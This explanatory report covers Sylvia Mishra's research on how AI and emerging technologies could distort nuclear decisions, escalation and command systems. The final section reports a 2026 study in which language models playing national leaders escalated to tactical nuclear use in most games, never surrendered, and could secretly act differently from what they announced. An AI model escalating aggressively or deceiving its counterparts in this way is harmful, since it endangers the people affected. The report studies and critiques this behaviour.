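# Sylvia Mishra on AI, emerging technologies and the risk of nuclear escalation

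## Who is Sylvia Mishra, and what problem does this work address?

Sylvia Mishra is a nuclear policy researcher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. She directs nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Before that she worked at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a group of nearly 300 past, present and future European leaders concerned with security policy.

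A leader whose officers report incoming missiles may have only minutes to judge whether the report is true and decide how to respond. Leaders faced this problem during the Cold War too, but new technologies change what they see and how fast they must act. Sensors and software deliver more data than a person can read, a forged video or a hacked feed can make some of it false, and events can move faster than anyone can check them. The same technologies might also help, for instance by weeding out false alarms. Mishra's work is mostly about the risk that a person with full authority over the weapons uses them because of a mistaken understanding of events, rather than the risk that a computer launches them by itself.

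### The career behind the work

Mishra came to the subject through work on South Asian security. She was at the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, from 2015 to 2018, according to her online career profile on The Org. She worked there on defence and security ties between India and the United States, according to her European Leadership Network biography. In the same years she took a master's degree at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, and held a visiting fellowship at its Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In April 2017 she published an article with CSIS, a Washington think tank, giving an Indian perspective on nuclear weapons in the Indian Ocean. In 2018 she was a Scoville Fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington.

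Mishra turned to technology at the European Leadership Network (ELN), which she joined in November 2020 as "New Tech Nuclear Officer" while working on a doctorate at King's College London. ELN had started a multi-year project that year, *Nuclear and New Technologies*, on what happens when many new technologies affect a nuclear decision at once. Her 2021 reports are part of that project.

She moved to IST in August 2022 as a senior associate and for a while kept an advisory post at ELN. In 2023 she was also a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, and in January 2024 she became IST's deputy director of nuclear policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's interview *Separating the hype from reality* (8 July 2025) describes her as deputy director in one paragraph and director in another, so she was probably promoted around then. She was still director in 2026, when she wrote in the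 Institute for Security and Technology's *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* about a training week that July. Several online biographies still list her earlier jobs as current.

### What nuclear command, control and communications does

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the American version as a "system of systems" and cites an estimate of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across the Air Force, Navy, Army and other parts of the Defense Department. Mishra, speaking for herself in the July 2025 interview, puts the number at about 204.

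People in the field often call NC3 the "fourth leg" of the US nuclear enterprise. The other three are land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers, together known as the triad. Planners wanted three so that at least one would survive if an enemy destroyed the others. Mishra says in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that Cold War planners then realised all three would be useless if nobody could detect an attack, reach the President and send out an order. She also calls NC3 the "foundation" of the whole enterprise, which is more accurate because the other three legs depend on it.

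Saltini and her co-authors list five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. In an imagined warning, a satellite's infrared sensor picks up the heat of a rocket, and ground radars track it as it climbs. Software works out the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time remaining, and officers at a command centre compare the result with other sources. These steps are all situation monitoring. Planning is the work of military staff, who draw up a set of possible responses and keep revising it. Decision-making happens when the President confers with advisers and picks one of those responses or decides to wait.

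If the President orders a launch, an encrypted emergency action message carries the order to the crews. This is called force direction. Submarines are hard to reach because water blocks most radio waves. The Navy uses very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites, whose signals penetrate seawater to some depth, and E-6B Mercury aircraft, which can relay orders if an enemy destroys communication centres on the ground. Force management is the routine work of keeping weapons and crews ready and always knowing which ones are ready.

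The network must also be able to carry an order to stop. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, named this as one of the three things NC3 does for the military, along with conveying when to shoot and proving that the order is authentic.

Other nuclear-armed states have built different systems. Saltini and colleagues write that China's is simpler and free of the Cold War hardware that the United States and Russia have to modernise without switching it off. India and Pakistan run smaller, more centralised systems, with command hubs close to their political centres. This tightens control but raises the worry of a single point of failure, where one strike or fault cuts the leadership off from its forces. A remedy designed for some 200 overlapping American systems may also not suit a country with far fewer.

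### Always and never

Any NC3 system must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. These two demands are in tension, a problem specialists call the always-never dilemma. Measures that serve the "always" are called positive control, and measures that serve the "never" are called negative control.

Permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, are a standard example of negative control. Another is the two-person rule, which requires two people to agree and act together. To strengthen positive control, a government that fears a surprise attack will kill its leader before any order goes out might authorise commanders in the field to launch on their own, which specialists call pre-delegation. This allows the weapons to be used even if the leader is dead, but it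 also means a frightened commander could start a nuclear war.

Saltini and colleagues list such measures in a table, and some are direct opposites. A state can keep its warheads mated to its missiles, or store them separately, which prevents a launch in panic but also rules out a quick one. It can plan to retaliate late, or it can adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing back before the enemy's weapons have exploded. Some measures involve no trade-off. Radios that resist jamming, for example, make an authorised launch more reliable without making an unauthorised one easier. But on the largest choices a government has to pick a point between "always" and "never", and the less time it expects to have, the more pressure it faces to favour "always".

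Launch on warning depends heavily on the warning being right. The main safeguard is dual phenomenology, which requires at least two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone treats it as real. Suppose a satellite detects a burst of heat that looks like a missile launch. If radar then finds nothing rising from that spot, the officers on duty have good reason to think the satellite detected something else.

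An example with invented numbers shows the rule's value. Suppose that on a given night the satellite and the radar each have one chance in 1,000 of mistaking something harmless for an attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong that night is one in a million. But the rule also raises the risk of missing a real attack. If each sensor would catch a real launch 95 times in 100, both would catch it only about 90 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025), and waiting for the second sensor uses up time.

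The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the two confirmations are independent. An intruder who corrupts both feeds, or a single faulty program that interprets both, can produce two confirmations of an attack that is not happening. This is one reason that what sits between the sensors and the President matters, as well as the sensors themselves.

It also matters when the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that two independent sensors must agree before US warning systems issue an alert, but their glossary says that two must agree before a state responds. Under the second version, a leader could already be considering a warning from one sensor, with limited time to decide, before the other has reported.

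### Stability, and how it fails by mistake

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for arms. If two rivals each keep missiles on submarines the other cannot find, neither gains much by attacking first, because the victim's submarines would survive to retaliate. If one of them then develops sensors good enough to locate the other's submarines, the exposed side has a reason to build more weapons and, in a crisis, to fire the ones it has before it loses them. This can happen even if neither side has become more aggressive. Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey (2021), in *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*, expect both arms race stability and crisis stability to suffer if new technologies and more players change how conflicts escalate.

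Inadvertent escalation is escalation caused by an act that the actor did not expect to be seen as crossing a threshold. It differs from an accident, such as a misfire, because the act is deliberate. *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control* (Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey, 2021) records that workshop participants discussed hypersonic missiles as an example. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. The participants worried about the missiles' ambiguity, and did not think they reach their targets sooner than existing intercontinental missiles. Some hypersonic missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A state that fires a conventional one at or near a nuclear-armed rival may know how limited its attack is, but the rival has to guess and may well assume the worst.

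Entanglement, the sharing of platforms, sensors or command systems between nuclear and conventional forces, could also lead to nuclear escalation. Most US NC3 systems support both kinds of mission, according to a 2015 report by the US Government Accountability Office that Saltini and colleagues quote. An enemy might disable a warning satellite purely to win a conventional battle, but Washington could mistake this for an attempt to blind the United States before a nuclear strike.

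Nobody has measured how likely any of this is. Some of the former officials at ELN's first workshop judged that misinterpretation or miscalculation is the greatest risk of nuclear use today, ahead of a deliberate strategic attack. Kubiak and colleagues add that it would probably grow out of a conventional war. The officials' view is informed opinion, based on their experience in relevant jobs. Mishra's research agenda makes most sense if they are right.

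### The main works

Mishra had co-authors on all five main works, and none of them is an experiment. The 2021 ELN reports mostly summarise what people said at workshops, so it is easy to mistake an unnamed participant's view for hers. The 2025 IST primers are background papers written in their authors' own voice. Her individual opinions are easiest to find in the July 2025 interview.

- March 2021, *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*. Katarzyna Kubiak of ELN was chief editor, with Mishra and Graham Stacey, a former senior British and NATO officer, as co-editors. It reports on an online pilot workshop of 15 January 2021, at which former and serving officials and policy experts worked through a worst-case scenario. Kubiak and colleagues name nine of them in an annex, while ELN's later account of the project puts the number at 20.

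- June 2021, *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control*. Mishra and colleagues, the same three people with Mishra now as first author, summarise a workshop that ELN held with the German Federal Foreign Office on 22 and 23 March. It drew 78 people on the first day and 69 on the second.

- December 2021, the European Leadership Network's *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2021). This report came out of a September workshop for a younger generation of experts. "Emerging and disruptive technologies", or EDTs, is the field's umbrella term for AI, cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles, deepfakes, drone swarms and the like. ELN announced the report without an author's name, so its claims are best credited to ELN.

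- July 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Alice Saltini, who had written a 2023 ELN report on AI in nuclear command, is first author, with Mishra and Philip Reiner of IST. They prepared this technical primer for a workshop that IST held in Washington on 10 April 2025. Much of the American system is secret, so they worked from open sources and acknowledge that they inferred some of what they describe.

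- September 2025, Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). This shorter primer, for the same workshop, covers the kinds of AI already at work in nuclear command and what might come next. The authors deliberately left out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and kept to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one bounded task such as spotting an anomaly in sensor data.

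## How could several new technologies together distort a nuclear decision?

Researchers on nuclear weapons have mostly studied new technologies one at a time, with separate literatures on AI, quantum technology and space weapons. ELN began its project on the grounds that a leader in a crisis would face all of them at once. Kubiak and colleagues call the combination of technologies "a distinct problem" that amplifies the difficulties each causes alone. They concede that it is hard to predict which combinations will matter.

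Several technologies could do more harm together than separately. For example, a leader might hear that a rival is preparing to attack and have two ways to check, satellite images and a video call to the rival's leader. If an enemy only disables the satellites or only fakes the call, the leader can still use the other check. If the enemy does both, the leader has no reliable way to check the report.

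The case supports only the claim that nobody can work out the technologies' joint effect by adding up their separate effects. The concern in ELN's project is mostly a stronger one, that the combinations make nuclear use more likely. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because technologies can also cancel each other out. For example, a better satellite network might expose the fake call.

### The three workshops of 2021

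In its January pilot, ELN put the problem to people who had held high office, including Curtis Scaparrotti, a former supreme commander of NATO forces in Europe; Franklin Miller, who had chaired NATO's nuclear policy committee; and John Gower, who had been responsible for nuclear matters at the British Ministry of Defence. Eight of the nine named participants came from NATO countries and one from Russia. ELN asked the group to imagine advising a nuclear-armed Western democracy under attack from a nuclear-armed autocracy, and to consider their nuclear options.

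The Oracle Partnership, a forecasting firm, prepared the technological side of the scenario, which covered drones, space and cyber threats, deepfakes, AI and quantum technology. The firm used patent databases and five years of online material about new products, some of it promotional.

Kubiak and colleagues describe a possible worst case. An unknown group causes a satellite collision, which sets off a chain of losses in orbit. Nobody knows who did it or how badly other powers have suffered, and governments put their forces on alert. They launch untested drones to replace the lost sensors, and the drones send back so much data that leaders need AI to sort it. Malware then corrupts the AI and cuts the links to the drones, which start acting on their own and may already be fighting each other. Leaders who can no longer trust their screens may assume that an attack has begun. When they try to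 talk to the enemy's leadership, they find several convincing versions of it.

One participant called the number of decisions a national leader must make in so short a time "stunning". Some thought that non-strategic nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, would be harder to shield from new technologies than strategic ones. Despite the scenario's alarming ending, the more experienced participants also felt that governments could deal with these problems once they had the political will.

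The European Leadership Network later overstated the result when it wrote that the exercise "validated assumptions" that technological complexity would add uncertainty and shorten decision time. The designers had written confusion and haste into the scenario, so participants could confirm at most that it seemed credible to them. Promotional material is also a poor guide to what a technology will do in a war.

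At the larger March workshop with the German Federal Foreign Office, experts, officials and people from industry met in four panels on arms control, the combined effects of new technologies, lessons from businesses that already use several of them, and possible benefits. According to Mishra and colleagues, participants agreed that information overload was adding to decision-makers' stress. They feared that it would lead either to paralysis or to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. They also agreed unanimously that losing human control of nuclear decisions could be disastrous, though some doubted that people could keep up with the flow of information.

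Participants saw a useful parallel in finance, where executives also make high-stakes decisions with too much data. The parallel is limited because traders get rapid feedback on thousands of decisions, while no living leader has fought a nuclear war.

In September the European Leadership Network (ELN) and three partners, the Oracle Partnership, the British American Security Information Council and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, asked younger experts to assess the risks and suggest ways to reduce them. The resulting report, published in December, lists twelve risks. Some, such as cultural bias and public pressure on leaders at home, concern human behaviour more than machines. Another is that governments will deploy a technology before it is ready. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's catalogue lists ELN as the report's publisher but names no author, so the list is not necessarily Mishra's own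 view.

### From a doubtful report to a wrong decision

The workshops' lists of dangers overlap, and several of the dangers can be read as steps in a single process. It starts with information that is false, or true but impossible to attribute. Kubiak and colleagues imagine a leader trying to work out whether a drone attack was intentional or caused by a faulty algorithm. The leader may know exactly what the drones hit, but the right response depends on whether the attack was intentional.

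The leader then turns to advisers and software. *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) describes two problems with relying on their advice. A sophisticated system can seem so objective that the leader accepts its judgement without understanding the reasoning behind it. Or the intelligence agencies, the military and the leader's own staff may use different algorithms and data and give contradictory advice, leaving the leader unable to choose.

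Checking all this takes time. Suppose a leader has 15 minutes and three conflicting reports, each of which takes four minutes to verify. That leaves three minutes for the decision itself, even if the missiles are no faster than before. The European Leadership Network's *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* lists hypersonic missiles, drone swarms, anti-satellite weapons and AI-powered cyber operations among the technologies that also speed up the fighting. An enemy who used them alongside deepfakes would leave the leader with more to check in less time.

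A leader in a hurry has good reason to delegate more to machines. One of the twelve risks in the European Leadership Network report of December 2021 is that people may not know whether they are in or out of the loop. The January scenario suggests how this could happen. A leader orders the drones to hold fire and believes they are obeying, but the links have failed and the drones are choosing their own targets. The leader might then sincerely tell the enemy that no attack is under way.

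The younger experts also listed "non-linear escalation", in which a conflict skips steps and a small event produces a huge response. Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, on which each side can stop and think at every rung, and skipping rungs removes those chances. In the January scenario, an outside group wrecks some satellites, and two governments that played no part in the attack may end up close to nuclear war.

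Researchers at King's College London had similar worries that year. They argued that technologies which distort information and undermine trust, among the public and within intelligence agencies, could destabilise deterrence (summarised in *Emerging technologies could risk catastrophic nuclear escalation*, 2021).

### Entanglement, seen from both sides

A leader can also misread an event that every sensor has reported correctly. Entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces makes this more likely. According to Saltini and colleagues, the overlap extends to decision-support systems, which combine data to show leaders what is happening and what their options are. They add that US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, hopes AI will help integrate nuclear and conventional forces more tightly, so the overlap may well grow.

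Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are fighting a limited conventional war. The defender has a satellite that detects the heat of missile launches. The satellite alerts the crews who protect airbases from conventional missiles and also warns the national leadership of nuclear ones.

The attacker's commanders want their conventional missiles to reach the airbases, so they dazzle the satellite with a laser for a few hours. This kills nobody and does no lasting damage. They have no plan to use nuclear weapons and see the laser as a restrained alternative to destroying the satellite.

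The defender's officers lose their feed and can't tell whether a laser, malware or a fault caused the outage, or how long it will last. Two kinds of sensor must agree before they treat an attack as real, and with one gone they must either trust radar alone or wait for a confirmation that may never come. A country planning a nuclear first strike might well begin by cutting this feed. As a precaution, the defender's leader moves mobile nuclear missiles out of bases where they would be easy to destroy.

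The attacker's satellites detect the movement. Its leaders consider the laser a minor part of the air campaign, so they don't realize they caused the alarm. They conclude that the defender is preparing to use nuclear weapons. Each side believes it has acted cautiously, and each now has evidence that the other is preparing for nuclear war.

Other new technologies would make this worse. A forged speech by the attacker's leader could seem to confirm the defender's fears, and a cyber attack could block the call that might resolve the confusion. Durkalec and colleagues discuss a similar case in which one side temporarily blinds satellites and hacks nuclear command systems during nuclear exercises. They think the other side could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear attack, depending in large part on the wider situation and how suspicious the two governments already were.

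### Do the combinations make nuclear use more likely?

The workshops could not show how the technologies combine to distort a decision, because they collected judgements and did not measure effects. The January pilot put six technologies into one scenario, so nobody could tell which technology or combination distorted decisions. A better test would give comparable teams the same crisis in four versions: with no disruption, with the satellites lost, with deepfakes, and with both. Suppose teams misread the crisis 10% of the time with no disruption and 20% of the time with either problem alone. If the effects simply added up, teams facing both would misread it 30% of the time. A result of 60% would be evidence for ELN's claim.

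The most serious challenge to the stronger claim came from a study by Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky, which ELN itself published. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and thank Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey for comments on their drafts. They accept that in a combination of technologies "the whole is different than the sum of its parts", but a different whole is not necessarily more dangerous.

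They divide an escalating regional war into five decisions: whether to send nuclear signals, whether to use a nuclear weapon first in a limited way, how to respond if the enemy does so, whether to widen the attacks, and whether to launch an all-out war. For each, they ask how technologies likely to matter between 2025 and 2030 would affect what a leader knows, how well the leader can deliberate, and whether forces will obey. They also ask whether the technologies would make nuclear use look more attractive than the alternatives. They find effects in both directions at all five points.

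The same technologies can have opposite effects at different moments. Durkalec and colleagues consider a combination of AI that helps locate targets, hypersonic missiles with low-yield nuclear warheads, and tools for disabling an enemy's satellites and networks. Before any nuclear use, this combination could tempt a leader to strike early, but after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon, it could allow a smaller and more precise reply than would otherwise be possible. Some of these capabilities may be gone by then, since a cyber weapon may work only once and satellites do not last long in a major war.

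New technologies could also encourage restraint. A leader losing a conventional war might use a cyber attack when the only other option was a nuclear strike. Strong missile defences could persuade an enemy that a very limited nuclear strike would fail. If each side could find the other's nuclear forces, both might avoid first use for fear of starting a war of mutual nuclear attrition. This last point contradicts the usual argument that vulnerable forces tempt a government to strike first, though Durkalec and colleagues accept that argument for all-out war.

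They also doubt that technology will decide the matter. Leaders would be thinking about defeat, their allies, public anger and their own survival, and in many cases these concerns may outweigh the technology. Kubiak and colleagues write that technological complexity brings far more uncertainty than Kennedy and Khrushchev faced in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but they offer no measurement to support this. Durkalec and colleagues point out that Soviet leaders noticed the large American nuclear alert during that crisis but seem to have been more impressed by the general military build-up around the Caribbean.

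Still, Durkalec and colleagues were reasoning about possible wars too, and they acknowledge that such reasoning cannot fully predict real outcomes. There are arguments on both sides, but they may not be equally strong. New technologies might help leaders in most crises yet raise the risk of nuclear war by making a few crises much worse. They might also prevent some of the worst cases, for instance by catching a false alarm. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The field may also lean towards pessimism. Mishra and colleagues cite a Livermore bibliography as showing that experts concentrate on the dangers of new technologies and largely neglect their benefits.

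Later work has mostly used the same methods. The European Leadership Network brought together ten experts in November 2023 to identify the combined risks to nuclear command. Mishra, Reiner and Doug Randall wrote the scenarios for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, an exercise whose hypothetical worlds "should not be viewed as fact".

Two pieces of work from February 2026 give some support to the argument that several new technologies could together distort a nuclear decision. In a report for the European Leadership Network, Ganna Pogrebna and Rishi Paul conclude that human judgement and AI can interact in ways that reinforce risk. Participants in the 2021 workshops feared something similar, but this conclusion also came from a workshop, not a test. Ihor Samokhodskyi tested six leading AI models by asking them about Russia's war in Ukraine in different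 languages. The language affected how likely the answers were to contain disinformation or propaganda. Two allied governments could therefore ask the same model the same question in different languages and get different accounts of a war, though the test covered chatbots, not the systems that advise on nuclear weapons.

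## Where does AI enter nuclear command, and what worries Mishra about it?

Computers have helped detect and describe possible nuclear attacks for decades, while the decision to launch has stayed with people. Mishra's two 2025 primers are mostly about the software those people use to understand what is happening and what they could do. In her July 2025 interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, she says she expects AI to spread furthest and create the most risk in three parts of the American nuclear command system: strategic warning (detecting and assessing a possible attack), decision support (presenting leaders with events and options) and adaptive targeting (re-ranking targets as intelligence arrives).

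### One alert, from sensor to President

Saltini and colleagues describe the route a signal would take through the American system after a satellite detects a burst of heat. They say less about how an error would pass along that route, but readers can infer this from their description.

Software first compares the burst of heat with the known signs of a missile launch. If the heat or the trajectory passes a preset threshold, the software classifies the event automatically. AI could look for patterns over time instead of using fixed thresholds, so it might identify a real launch sooner. It might also misclassify a civilian rocket as a missile. Every later system would then analyse the event as a missile, although the satellite had detected only heat.

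An alert requires a second, independent sensor, such as a ground radar, to detect the threat too. Radar algorithms are already designed to distinguish warheads from other objects. AI could combine the satellite and radar data faster and get better at spotting decoys. But if the software uses the satellite's classification to interpret a faint radar echo, an error in that classification makes a false confirmation from the radar more likely.

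The alert then reaches a command centre, where officials compare it with other sources, such as radar aircraft. By then, an automated system has already merged the raw data and assessed the threat. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors that operators used to see in separate systems. This lets operators assess threats faster, but an officer who sees only the combined picture may not notice that two sensors disagree.

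Decision-support software checks the alert against intelligence databases and shows commanders their options. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments. The software would calculate an impact point and countdown for the misidentified rocket as precisely as for a real missile, and that precision could make the false alarm more convincing.

In the next step, adaptive targeting, AI could move the supposed launch site up the target list and prepare the technical details of a strike on it. Officers are supposed to review such changes before anyone acts on them. If they miss the error, the President receives a false report of an attack and a detailed plan for responding to it.

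If the President then decides to launch, existing software can quickly compose an authenticated order, and AI could help route it through damaged networks. A fault at this stage could delay an order to stop.

### When two sensors share a mistake

Using one AI model to interpret two sensors could weaken the protection that a second sensor gives against false alarms. As a hypothetical example, not taken from Mishra, suppose each sensor raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will raise false alarms on the same night once in a million nights, or about once in 2,700 years. If the shared model makes the second sensor repeat one in ten of the first one's errors, this will happen once in 10,000 nights (1/1,000 × 1/10), or about once in 27 years.

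The shared model might also make each sensor more accurate. Suppose it cuts each sensor's false alarms to one night in 10,000, but the second still repeats a tenth of the first one's errors. Both would then give a false alarm on one night in 100,000, ten times as often as the less accurate but independent pair. Testing each sensor separately would show a large improvement but would not reveal that the pair had become less safe.

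### Narrow AI and predictable machines

Mishra and Reiner say that the AI now entering nuclear command is narrow, meaning it cannot apply what it learns from one task to another. Their examples include programs that predict equipment failures, recognise mobile launchers in satellite images or search messages for signs of rising tension. Early-warning systems use an older kind of AI that follows human-written rules to identify launches.

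Planners have favoured deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output. Engineers can test such a system with a recorded false alarm and know that it will respond the same way next time. But if its rules misclassify a certain kind of rocket as a missile, it will make that error every time.

The primer is less clear about expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement. Mishra and Reiner call them deterministic and therefore well suited to nuclear command, but also say that they improve with experience. A system that keeps learning may later respond differently to the same input, so engineers would have to test it again after each change. The primer's evidence for the planners' preference is also thin, because it cites a technology company's web page rather than a military document.

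Mishra and Reiner list several obstacles to wider use. AI is hard to protect from deliberate deception and hard to run safely when communications are failing. Military training data is scarce, and there are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack. AI systems are also attractive targets for hackers. Armed forces are slow to change their doctrine and training, and new legal and ethical rules could delay deployment further.

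Mishra and Reiner kept artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) out of the primer, although they think it is possible and would matter for nuclear command. This leaves a gap, because much of the primer's introduction is about general-purpose models and AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks. These are too general to count as narrow AI, whether or not they amount to general intelligence, so the primer's reassuring account of bounded, predictable tools doesn't apply to them.

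### How much AI is already there?

Mishra says in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that AI is already "an unavoidable reality" in many systems that feed into nuclear command. Her claim is easy to accept if AI includes rule-based missile warning, but it is little evidence of whether newer kinds, such as large language models, are in use.

For those, Saltini and colleagues rely on indirect evidence. One example is a Navy data link that BAE Systems is developing. The company doesn't mention AI, but they conclude from official statements and technical requirements that the next version will probably include it. They also call it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories. But these projects involve research and evaluating models' risks, and a laboratory can test what a chatbot knows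 about nuclear weapons without connecting it to a warning system.

General Cotton gave stronger evidence when he led Strategic Command and called AI "central" to modernising nuclear command. His statement shows what Strategic Command wants, but not what it has installed. The primers make a good case that AI will enter warning and decision support, but they can't establish how far it already has.

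### US policy from 2018 to 2026

Mishra and Reiner trace a change in how American officials talk about AI in nuclear command. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, contained no mention of AI, only a promise of new technology for displaying and analysing information. By 2025 Strategic Command was telling Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner see this as evidence that integration is gaining momentum, but acknowledge that it could also mean officials have become more willing to discuss it.

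The promise to keep a human in the loop dates from the 2022 review. It covers every action critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* recalls that the drafters put it in a paragraph about unintended escalation, after several years of debate among academics and think tanks. Strategic Command repeated the promise in 2025.

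The Trump administration reaffirmed it in May 2026, according to Mia Clarke's 2026 factsheet for the Arms Control Association. There may be no new posture review to restate it. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has opted for a less formal "nuclear strategy review".

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a broader order on AI in national security, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", and replaces an earlier memorandum and the guidance issued under it. It also orders the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the May promise. A classified annex was due within the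 same 90 days.

Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft still had to pass the full Congress. Even if it became law, AI could help choose the targets presented to a President.

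### A race without shared tests

In the Institute for Security and Technology interview, Mishra says she worries most that more nuclear-armed states will race to put AI into their command systems once they see its military advantages. If one government heard that its rival could now confirm an attack in seconds, it might rush its own system into service for fear of being too slow. The rival could then cite that system as a reason to speed up again.

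Her second worry is that states would be racing with little idea of what their adversaries are doing. A government that can't see how its rival uses AI may assume the worst. If the rival's forces suddenly go on alert, the government can't tell whether the rival's leaders ordered this or acted on a software error.

Mishra's third worry is the lack of international standards for using AI safely in nuclear command. The United States, China and Russia have not agreed how to test whether an algorithm is robust, meaning it keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to fool it. They can therefore learn little from one another's assurances that a system has passed a test.

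The Institute for Security and Technology held a workshop in April 2025 where about 60 people discussed these problems, including a former head of Strategic Command, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. The institute gave them four imagined futures, ranging from careful cooperation to an AI arms race, and asked them not to "fight the scenario".

The Institute for Security and Technology published three takeaways that December in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). The first was that stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. The second was that policymakers, officers and engineers urgently need war games that test decision-support tools under pressure. The third, which supports Mishra's concern about testing, was that no existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of military AI, let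 alone AI in nuclear command.

The evidence for a race is more mixed. The June 2026 memorandum says that competitors kept deploying military AI while bureaucracy slowed the United States. Mishra fears this kind of reasoning, but the memorandum is about military AI in general. Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, left the workshop with a different impression of nuclear command. In the institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), he says that nuclear command's operators distrust powerful new tools and that military purchasing can't keep up with innovation. He still expects AI to "seep" into many of the systems over time. This would be slower than a race, and perhaps harder to notice, because no single upgrade would look like a decision to rely on AI.

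The June memorandum also requires American defence and intelligence agencies to draw up standard tests for AI within 120 days. In the United States, those tests could help with the third worry, but they would not give Washington and Beijing a test that both accept.

### Would a leader ever defer to a machine?

One objection is that no leader would let a computer decide whether to start a nuclear war. Leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves, and Cotton has said that AI should never make it. Clarke finds that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have endorsed human control, as have India and Pakistan. The operators' distrust of new tools is another safeguard.

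The objection is probably right about the launch decision, but a machine can mislead a leader without making that decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns of automation bias and of hallucinations, in which a model produces false information. A President who distrusts computers might insist on hearing from three advisers. If all three have read the same flawed AI summary, they will repeat its error, and their agreement will sound independent.

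Much therefore depends on what "in the loop" requires. Clarke quotes a Pentagon definition from 2012, under which a person must select the targets and authorise a weapon to engage them. It doesn't require that the person be able to check the information behind the choice. The American nuclear promise is better on this point because it covers "informing" the President as well as carrying out orders. Congress used narrower language in its defence act for 2025, which requires human action only in carrying out a President's decisions. Even the broader promise doesn't specify what the human must be able to see or how long they should have to check it, so an officer who approves a fused picture in 30 seconds, with no access to the raw data, would arguably satisfy it.

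### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The 2026 reports of AI models using nuclear weapons came from a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, mostly against one another. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

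At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only one of those was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne's deadlines were final turns after which a losing position became permanent. They did not give the model less time to think, so the result is not direct evidence about decisions made under the deadline of a nuclear warning. Payne also notes that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

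The games provide little evidence about the narrow systems in the primers. A program that classifies heat signatures doesn't compete for territory or decide whether to escalate. Payne also didn't test how a human leader would respond to a model's advice. Some scenarios pushed the models towards aggression, for instance with the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press on. The tournament had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts.

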